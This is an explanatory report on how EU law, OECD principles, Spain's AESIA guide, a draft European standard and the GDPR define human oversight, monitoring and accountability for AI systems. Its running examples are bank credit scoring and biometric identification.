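# Human oversight and monitoring in AI governance frameworks: how regulators and auditors define them

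## What do oversight, monitoring and accountability mean, and which documents define them?

Human oversight, monitoring and accountability are duties that most laws, standards and audit guides for artificial intelligence place on the organisations that build or use it. Roughly, oversight means that people can intervene in a system's operation, monitoring means that someone measures how the system behaves in use, and accountability means that someone answers for it. Lawmakers and standards bodies often use these words together, but they disagree about the boundaries between them.

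Oversight, monitoring and accountability can be illustrated by a bank that uses a system to score loan applications and normally refuses those below a certain score. A loan officer exercises human oversight by reading the tax returns of a low-scoring freelance translator, deciding that the system has mistaken an uneven income for a weak one, and granting the loan. Another team does the monitoring, counting each month how many scores turned out to be wrong and checking whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups of applicants. Accountability means that when the regulator asks why the bank refused so many older applicants in the spring, a named executive has to reply and face the consequences if the reply is inadequate.

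None of these people can do the others' work. Suppose the system's error rate rises from 2 in 100 to 3 in 100. An officer who handles 40 files a month will encounter an average of 1.2 errors instead of 0.8, a difference nobody could tell from chance. A team that looks at 20,000 files will see 600 errors instead of 400 and will almost certainly notice the rise. But the team's monitoring does not get the translator a loan. The executive has to answer for the work of both the officer and the team, but may never have opened a file or read a chart.

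Plain working definitions follow from the case:

- Human oversight is the set of arrangements that let people understand, watch, override or stop an AI system.
- Monitoring is repeated or continuous measurement of a system in use, by people or by software.
- Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and answer for a system and to bear the consequences.

Official texts depart from all three, and these differences have a short history. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, requires human overseers to be able to monitor a system's operation, so oversight there includes some monitoring. Other drafters put risk management under accountability.

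### Where the vocabulary comes from

Much of the EU's wording goes back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 8 April 2019. Their source was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which the European Commission had set up but which Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, describes as independent. The group named three ways to arrange oversight, and the online entry *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces its definitions:

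- Human-in-the-loop is the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system". The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system's operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it.

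At the bank, a loan officer who signs off every decision is in the loop. Staff are on the loop if they watch a dashboard and can halt the system while it grants and refuses loans by itself. Managers are in command when they decide that the system may score car loans but not mortgages.

The meanings of "human-in-the-loop" and "human-on-the-loop" have shifted since 2019. The 2019 definition of human-in-the-loop requires only that a person be able to intervene, so a bank whose officers may open any file, but mostly don't, could arguably claim to meet it. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary from In Principle, uses a stricter definition, in which the process cannot finish without a person's conscious, active involvement. The stricter definition is more useful because it excludes decisions that a person could have reviewed but didn't have to. For human-on-the-loop, the *Human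 oversight guideline* (2025) from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, paraphrases the 2019 definition but replaces "design cycle" with "life cycle", while the In Principle commentary omits design and keeps only ongoing monitoring of an automated process. The term now commonly means that the system acts by default while a person watches and can intervene. Anyone comparing two documents that both ask for a "human in the loop" should check which definition each one uses.

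The expert group also proposed that the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. The law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission issues ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* highlights this trade-off. On that view, the loan officer is one safeguard among several, and better measurement can partly make up for weaker oversight by the officer.

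When EU legislators wrote the AI Act, they cited the group's guidelines in the preamble and borrowed its idea of systems that people can appropriately control and oversee. But they left the three labels out of Article 14, the Act's main provision on human oversight.

The other early source is the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* from the OECD, an organisation of 38 countries. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. The EU's legal definition of an AI system follows the OECD's almost word for word.

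The OECD's AI principles arrange oversight, monitoring and accountability differently from the EU's rules. "Human agency and oversight" appears under the rule of law and human rights, as an example of a safeguard that organisations should put in place. In 2024, ministers added the power to override, repair or safely shut down a system that misbehaves, which appears under robustness, security and safety. Accountability has its own principle, which says that those who play an active part in a system's lifecycle should answer for its proper functioning, according to their role. The 2024 revision also moved risk management there, along with traceability, which means keeping records of data, processes and decisions that are good enough for someone to investigate an output later. Monitoring has no principle of its own, but the definition of a system's lifecycle includes a phase called "operate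 and monitor".

### Who oversees whom

So far "oversight" has meant a person over a system. The same word does two other jobs in AI governance.

A board of directors oversees a company. Its members want to know whether management has a policy on AI, which systems the company runs, and whether staff report problems upwards, but they will probably never see an individual credit score. Human-in-command falls between this kind of oversight and the loan officer's, because management usually decides whether to use a system at all.

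Oversight can also mean a public authority supervising a market, rather than a person watching a model's outputs. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* uses the word this way when it reports stronger "AI Office oversight". The AI Office is the European Commission's supervisory body for AI. It can demand information from companies, inspect their premises and fine them within the part of the market that EU law assigns to it. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The 2019 expert group also used this sense when it asked, in the passage with the three loop models, that public enforcers be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate.

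Because "oversight" is ambiguous, a bank with a diligent board committee and an attentive regulator could truthfully describe its credit-scoring system as "subject to oversight" even if no employee has the authority to reverse a score. *In Principle* extends the word further, distinguishing a narrow sense, the subject of Article 14, from a broad sense that includes risk management, record-keeping and monitoring after release.

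### What force the documents have

The bank's risk in ignoring one of these texts depends on whether the text is binding. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU chose binding rules.

**Binding law** creates duties that an authority can enforce. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, and a company that breaches the AI Act can face a fine or an order to withdraw its system from the market. The duties are in the numbered articles, and the recitals before them give the legislators' reasons. A recital creates no duty by itself, but courts and authorities use recitals to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Some of the most concrete language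 on oversight appears only in the recitals. Recital 73, for instance, describes constraints, built in "where appropriate", that the system itself cannot override, but Article 14 does not require them.

**Official guidance** tells companies how an authority interprets the law. AESIA states at the front of its guide that the guide is not legally binding and neither replaces nor develops the legislation. A bank that departs from guidance breaks no rule by doing so, but it risks the people who may investigate it disagreeing with its interpretation of the law.

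**Voluntary frameworks** include the OECD principles, the 2019 ethics guidelines and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to implement. A voluntary framework can still bind a company if a customer writes it into a contract or a legislature refers to it in a statute.

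**Technical standards** turn general aims into procedures that someone can check. Most are voluntary too. In the EU, European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, a company that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity. Authorities then presume that the company complies with the duties the standard covers. A company may choose another route, but it then has to show that it complies. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025.

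**Audit guides** set out which questions auditors should ask and what evidence they should collect. Their force comes from whoever receives the audit report, such as a board, a regulator or a parliament.

Duties can also move between these categories. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for post-market monitoring plans, which set out how a company will collect and analyse data on its system after release. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Companies must still have a plan, but they can now choose its form.

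### Roles in the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. If the bank buys its scoring system from a software firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the system and uses it under its own name, it is both. Very roughly, the provider must make oversight possible, and the deployer must assign people to carry it out.

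Most of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. The Act has four levels of risk: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems that need only be transparent (chatbots, for example), and everything else. When the Commission drafted the law, it expected about 85% of systems to fall into the last group and face no requirements, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, as with AI in a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Annex III includes credit scoring, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the example of a score that denies someone a loan.

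A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules because it does not materially influence decisions. That argument is unlikely to help a credit scorer, because it is unavailable for any system that profiles people, and credit assessment systems usually do so in some way, as Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out.

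Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment, which demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. An outside body has to take part for some systems, but among the uses listed in Annex III, this currently concerns only biometric systems such as facial recognition. The firm that sells the bank its scoring system therefore assesses its own product, and no independent examiner has to check the product's human oversight features before it reaches the market.

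### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the current dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duty, first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
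| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules then in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The National Law Review counts credit assessment among the uses whose deadline moved to December 2027. Legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time.

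Because of the delay, the Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems still do not legally bind anyone in December 2026. There is no enforcement record, and guides such as AESIA's describe how to comply with rules that have never been applied to a real company. Other laws that touch on human involvement in decisions, above all data protection law, are already in force.

The bank may have longer to comply than the table shows. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, the exemption covers the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the provider can keep selling units of the same unchanged design. A scoring system that a software firm first sells in November 2027 could therefore reach new banks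 for years without meeting the oversight requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030. For these older systems, the Commission's FAQ gives a cut-off of 2 August 2026 and a public-sector deadline of 31 December 2030, but the article's dates apply because the FAQ is guidance and not law.

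## What must a human overseer be able to do under the EU AI Act?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to deliver it so that overseers can understand and monitor the system, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the results, overrule them, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must find and equip the overseers. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties but did not change the wording of Article 14, as the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows.

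### What the provider has to build

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including with suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The duty concerns what the system makes possible, so a software firm that sells a bank a scoring system with an excellent review screen has met it even if the bank's staff never open the screen. If nobody could oversee the system, the firm has not met the duty, however careful the bank's staff are.

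Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses outside that purpose that the provider could have predicted, such as a branch manager running job applicants through the loan score. Oversight matters most for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. So a firm should not sell a poor scoring system and rely on loan officers to catch its mistakes. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, therefore treats risk management as part of oversight, and advises companies to reassess the risks regularly once a system is running.

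Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build measures into the system when technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. At a bank, a built-in measure might hold every refusal of a self-employed applicant until an officer has opened the file, and a measure for the deployer might be a weekly recheck of 50 refusals. A provider could in principle build in little beyond basics such as a way to stop the system, and put its other safeguards in the instructions. That would be a weak arrangement, because busy staff may skip a recheck, while a hold in the software would still work.

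### The five abilities

Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations and monitoring its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies. The loan officer would need to know, for instance, that the scores are less reliable for people with irregular incomes. Noticing anomalies is harder. One officer sees too few files to spot a small rise in the error rate, so a provider who takes point (a) seriously has to show officers figures drawn from the whole bank. AESIA gives an example of this kind, a system that proposes welfare payments to families. The officials who decide should learn in plain language how often its predictions of hardship come true and whether it treats similar families alike. (Other articles govern the systematic measurement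 of a system in use.)

Point (b) requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially in systems that give people information or recommendations for a decision. A provider might argue that a warning on the login screen achieves that. Experiments on overseers offer evidence on whether being aware of the bias helps people resist it.

Under point (c), the overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. AESIA recommends counterfactuals as one such tool. A counterfactual states what would have changed the result. Unlike a score of 540 alone, the statement "This application would have passed if the applicant had 2,000 euros less in card debt" gives an officer something to check against the file.

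Under point (d), the overseer must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs, but they could differ in the bank example. An officer disregards the score by judging the translator's application without it. They override it by changing a refusal to an approval before the letter goes out. If the system cut the translator's credit limit overnight, they reverse that by restoring the old limit.

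Point (e) covers intervening in the system's operation or halting it in a safe state, through a "stop" button or something similar. At the bank, a safe state could be a queue in which applications wait for staff. Switching a system off isn't always safe, since an insulin pump that stopped delivering insulin could put its user in hospital. AESIA adds that the organisation should have a continuity plan so that work can go on without the system.

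According to AESIA, points (d) and (e) together determine the level of human oversight. That seems right about the overseer's power, but an officer who can overrule any score without knowing which ones are wrong will help few applicants.

### What the deployer has to supply

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the easiest of these to check. If a loan officer has to ask a manager before departing from a score, and the manager always refuses, the officer has no practical authority, even if their job description includes it.

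"Support" is the vaguest term. It could plausibly cover time, technical help and enough colleagues, but the Act mentions none of these. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the Act doesn't limit how many files an officer handles or set a minimum time for each file.

The table shows how the two articles would divide some failures at the bank.

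| What goes wrong | Whose failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The screen shows a score and nothing that helps an officer interpret it | Provider | Article 14(4)(c) |
| The provider knows that scores are unreliable for irregular incomes and doesn't tell the bank | Provider | Article 14(4)(a) |
| Staff can't halt the system without losing pending applications | Provider | Article 14(4)(e) |
| Officers have had no training on the system | Deployer | Article 26(2), training |
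| Officers may not depart from a score | Deployer | Article 26(2), authority |
| The instructions call for a weekly recheck and the bank skips it | Deployer | Article 26(1), duty to follow the instructions |
| Officers have two minutes per file | Deployer, arguably | Article 26(2), support |
| Officers confirm nearly every refusal because the screen opens with a red "REFUSE" and the bank pays them for speed | Probably both | Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) |

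Responsibility is hardest to assign in the last row. The provider can point to its warning about automation bias and to the bank's bonus scheme, while the bank can point to its training course and to the red banner. An investigator would want to know how officers behave with the banner and without the bonus, but neither article expressly requires anyone to find out.

Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that repurposed a marketing tool to score loan applicants would have to meet Article 14 itself, and could no longer blame the vendor for an interface that wasn't designed for credit decisions.

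### A face match that two people must check

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The Commission's draft guidance excludes identifying someone who presents themselves at a door sensor, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*.

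Suppose national law allows a football club to compare faces at its gates with photographs of banned supporters, and the system reports a match for a man in the queue. Before the club can act on the match, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately compare the camera image with the photograph on file and conclude that both show the same man. If they both confirm the match, a steward can turn him away, but if either of them doubts it, the club can't use the match at all. The rule covers any "action or decision" based on the identification, so even pulling him out of the queue to ask for his passport would arguably have to wait until both reviewers had confirmed the match.

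Recital 73 relaxes the procedure slightly. The two people may work for different organisations, one of them may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate checks automatically.

How much protection this gives depends on what "separately" means. Suppose the system produces 200 false matches in a season, and each reviewer working alone would wrongly confirm one in ten. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the club will turn away about 2 innocent people. If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, it will turn away about 20. Even if both reviewers judge for themselves, the real figure would probably fall in between, because some pairs of faces fool nearly everyone. The Act doesn't specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer, but hiding it would help keep the number low.

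The exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but only where EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate. A police force can't make that judgement for itself. Where such a law exists, a single officer may verify a match, but the rest of Article 14 still applies. When police search recorded footage, Article 26(10) also bars them from making decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output.

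Oddly, the exception covers the settings where a false match can do the most harm. A misidentified suspect or asylum seeker may lose their liberty, which is far worse than a supporter missing a game. The exception is far easier to justify in an emergency, when an officer looking for an armed man may have no time to wait for a colleague, than for an asylum file that sits on a desk for months. Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of these areas.

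### Adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, state that a system can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which human review doesn't change. For example, a system intended to score credit has the same purpose whether or not an officer reviews the score. Providers have a reason to argue otherwise, because they could then avoid Article 14's human oversight requirements by promising that a human would make the final decision.

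Human involvement can still matter under Article 6(3), which exempts systems that fall within a listed use but don't materially influence decisions. The provider assesses this itself and has to show that at least one of four conditions holds. What people do around the system can help to show how limited its task is. The draft gives examples for each condition:

- **Narrow procedural task.** A system may sort visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it labels documents as useful or less useful.
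- **Improving completed human work.** A system may flag contradictions in a finished report, but not propose a substantially different conclusion.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** A system may compare officials' completed benefit decisions with earlier ones and point out the differences for someone to review.
- **Preparatory task.** A system may give an official the relevant legal provisions. A recommendation on the particular case goes too far.

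The European Commission interprets all four grounds for exemption narrowly. It also assesses connected components as a whole, so a provider can't split a scoring system into modules, or into AI agents that pass work to one another, and claim an exemption for each.

The condition on patterns in past decisions is the most interesting one for human oversight, because it requires "proper human review", which the draft says must be meaningful and comprehensive. The reviewer has to weigh the system's finding together with the material that the original decision-maker considered, and the system has to explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. If software reports that a teacher's marks were unusually harsh, someone has to reread the essays, not just the statistics. This review helps keep a system out of the high-risk class, yet the draft describes it more specifically than Article 14 describes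 the "effective" oversight required for systems in that class.

The draft could also make Article 14 apply to companies that don't think of themselves as selling high-risk products. If the maker of a general-purpose system such as a chatbot presents it as suitable for almost anything, and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. Hogan Lovells call this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules.

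The consultation on the draft guidelines ran until 23 July 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page still described the text as a draft in September. *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national authorities to follow them.

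### The Spanish guide

Article 14 lists abilities but does not specify how to test for them. AESIA's guide offers one test, which it calls a forced error. The provider builds a mode in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer switches it on before release or during training and watches how its staff respond. In one example, the system proposes a welfare payment that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to notice the error, mark it as wrong and enter the correct amount. The mode should exist only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could harm someone.

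A bank could run the same exercise by planting 20 bad scores among 200 applications and counting how many its officers catch. This is a much better check than asking whether they attended a course on automation bias. However, officers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual. AESIA also gives no pass mark, so if the officers catch 12 of the 20, the bank has learned something useful about its staff but still doesn't know whether its oversight is "effective" in the legal sense.

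For high-risk uses, AESIA's guide usually recommends a human in the loop, who validates each action before it takes effect. It advises against a human on the loop, who can only correct actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. The deployer chooses the level of autonomy, and the provider supplies the mechanisms for it. Under either model, the system should record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. If these records show that officers agreed with the system in all of 10,000 cases, an examiner can investigate whether the system is highly accurate or the officers aren't reading the files.

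AESIA's preference for validating every action doesn't fit every system. In the agency's other running example, a doctor validates or adjusts each insulin dose before the patient's pump delivers it. Automated pumps already on sale adjust insulin every few minutes, so no doctor could approve each change. For such a device, oversight has to consist of limits, alarms and later review.

The guide ends with 32 items of documentation that a company could keep. It assigns 20 to the provider, 11 to the deployer and 1 to both. Half concern how the system meets other requirements, such as risk management and cybersecurity. One item is a manual that describes the forced-error mode, but no item is a record of how staff performed when the mode was on, so a company could have every item on the list without learning whether its overseers catch mistakes.

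### The draft European standard

The guide is a stopgap until European standards arrive. AESIA expected prEN 18229-1 to cover human oversight, and so did VDE, a German engineering association, in its February 2026 article *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems*. The drafters have since given human oversight its own document, prEN 18229-3, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* is now titled "Logging".

The draft standard was published on 7 August 2026, and the German public enquiry ends on 7 October, according to the German standards institute's page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Anyone can comment during the enquiry, before the standards bodies settle the text. Because the standard is not yet final, following it brings no presumption of conformity.

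The table of contents that DIN has published shows a more practical approach than Article 14's. Oversight starts from risk scenarios and a "reaction timeframe", which suggests that providers will have to consider how quickly a person must act for the intervention to help. Other clauses cover overseers' overload and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as with the insulin pump. Another covers testing for automation bias, whereas the Act requires only awareness of it. There are separate functional requirements for "disregard", "override", "reverse" and the transition to a safe state.

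The draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. At the bank, these could be a weekly recheck of refusals, an alert that sends an unusual file to an officer, and an employee who watches the system as it works. None of the three category names refers to approving every decision in advance, which the Spanish agency AESIA usually recommends for high-risk uses. A provider that followed the standard might therefore oversee its system differently from one that followed AESIA's guide, and only the standard could bring a presumption of conformity.

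For remote biometric identification, the draft has clauses on reviewers' independence and competence and on technical ways to prevent unreviewed identifications. At the football club, software could keep a biometric match from reaching the stewards until two people had recorded their answers, so the double check wouldn't depend on anyone's self-control.

To speed up the work, the technical board overseeing it decided in October 2025 that key AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the enquiry vote was positive, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This removes a stage at which national members could reject a text. Outsiders may also find the process hard to follow. DIN sells the draft for 105.20 euros and up, and the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up the issue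 of transparency on 27 November, according to its *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Does "effective" mean anything yet?

Critics of Article 14 mainly object that it requires effective oversight but provides no measure of effectiveness. It doesn't specify what share of errors overseers should catch, how fast they should react, or how often they should disagree with the system. Yet a company that breaches it can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The legal scholar Johann Laux argued in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that the Act addresses overseers' competence but gives little guidance on how to achieve effective oversight and leaves developers' obligations underdefined.

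There are good reasons to keep numbers out of Article 14. No single number would suit both a credit scorer and an insulin pump, and a catch rate fixed in law in 2024 might be outdated by 2027. EU product law often states a general aim and leaves the details to standards. But this approach works only if someone supplies the numbers elsewhere, and AESIA hasn't, while the standard is unfinished. It also gives private standards bodies a large say in how much protection people get, which makes the complaints about transparency more serious.

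Laux also proposed a distinction that would make "effective" easier to define. He calls a person's role constitutive when there is no decision until that person acts. In other arrangements, the person corrects a decision that the system has made or shaped. An officer who must sign every refusal can fail by signing without reading, which the bank would need to test for with planted errors. An officer who may reopen automatic refusals can fail by never reopening any, so the bank would need to check whether wrongly refused applicants ever reach a human. Article 14 applies the same list of abilities to both officers. Laux's remedy was to assume that overseers are fallible and design institutions around that assumption, much as democracies do with officeholders.

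Another complaint is that providers can use the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" to weaken the list. Some flexibility is necessary, since a system that only produces a monthly written assessment hardly needs an emergency stop. But the text is unclear on whether proportionality allows a provider to omit an ability or only to adjust its extent. The second reading fits better with paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight of every high-risk system. In practice, though, the provider usually decides this in its own conformity assessment.

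Lena Enqvist's *'Human oversight' in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) examined the Commission's original proposal by asking what oversight is, when it happens and who performs it. Legislators have since answered part of the last question by adding Article 26(2), which had no equivalent in the 2021 proposal. The Act's division between design and staffing is sensible, because only the software firm can redesign the screen and only the bank can hire another officer. But this division provides no way to deal with failures that arise from the combination of the two, like the red banner and the speed bonus. AESIA's forced-error test comes closest to doing so of the available measures, because the provider has to build it and the deployer has to run it with its own staff.

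The staffing half is also further from having usable criteria. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's page on prEN 18229-3, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, rather than for a bank that only uses a purchased system. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026. Those guidelines would be the natural place to explain what "support" means and whether two minutes per file can ever be enough.

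## When does human involvement count as meaningful in data protection law?

According to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement in a decision is meaningful when someone with the authority and competence to change the decision actually considers the case. Such involvement can put the decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act serves a different purpose, and a high-risk credit scorer stays high-risk however many people review its scores.

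### What depends on the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The EU Court of Justice treated the article as a prohibition in principle in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its main ruling on the article, so people don't have to invoke the right for it to apply.

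The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

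A human can therefore be involved before or after the decision. If a loan officer properly examines the freelance translator's application before the bank refuses it, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the bank refuses the application automatically and an officer reviews it because the translator complains, that review is one of the safeguards Article 22 requires.

This gives companies a reason to appoint reviewers who approve decisions without examining them. Suppose the bank's system proposes 3,000 refusals a month. Reading each file for 15 minutes would take 750 hours, or about five full-time employees. Clicking "confirm" after 20 seconds would take less than 17 hours. If the clicking counted as human involvement, the bank could escape Article 22 with about two days of work a month.

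The translator would then be worse off than with no reviewer. They could demand that a human look at a fully automated refusal, but they would have no such right under Article 22 if someone had approved the refusal without examining the case. The bank also wouldn't have to tell them that the decision was automated, so they would probably never learn that there was anything to challenge.

### The regulators' test

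The European authorities addressed this problem in their guidelines on Article 22, finalised in February 2018. A company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To count, oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The authorities also expect companies to record how far humans are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, which analyses the risks of processing personal data.

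It is fairly easy to check whether officers have authority and competence, but much harder to show that they actually influence decisions. If the system is right about 99 applications in 100, even a perfectly careful officer who handles 40 files a month will overrule it only about once every ten weeks, so an investigator can learn little from how often one officer departs from the score. Better evidence would be how long officers keep files open, whether they look at the tax returns, and how often all of the bank's officers together overrule the score.

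The guidelines don't specify a minimum review time or an expected rate of disagreement. They aren't binding, although the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

### SCHUFA and the score that others rely on

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a reviewer at a different company from the one that produced the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that it calculates to predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

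The data protection authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU court whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. On 7 December 2023, the CJEU held that it could. The judges went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges found it broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay.
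- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, too low a score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ would have had a right to an explanation, but SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain its scoring and the lender generally lacked the information to do so. The court concluded that a credit agency's score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Such scoring is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that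 German law provided a valid exception, and the EU judges left that question for it to decide.

This makes a nominal reviewer less useful for avoiding Article 22. If a lender draws strongly on a credit score, the agency that produced it has already made a decision under Article 22, even if an employee of the lender opens every file. The judges didn't ask how much authority or competence the lender's staff had.

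They also didn't define "strongly". A 2023 commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out that it was less clear whether a score could be a decision, and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. A lender that refused 70% of low-scoring applicants might get a different answer. Even a high refusal rate doesn't prove reliance, because an officer who never saw the score might turn down the same people. The bank could test this by hiding the scores in a sample of files and comparing officers' decisions with their usual ones. If the refusal rate for low scorers fell from 97% to 60%, that would show the officers had been relying on the score.

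How far the ruling applies to a bank that calculates its own scores is debatable. The court's broad reading of "decision" would cover such scores, but its concern about the missing explanation would not apply, since the bank has both the score and the method. The regulators' test is probably more useful for such banks.

### The United Kingdom makes automation easier

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply retroactively.

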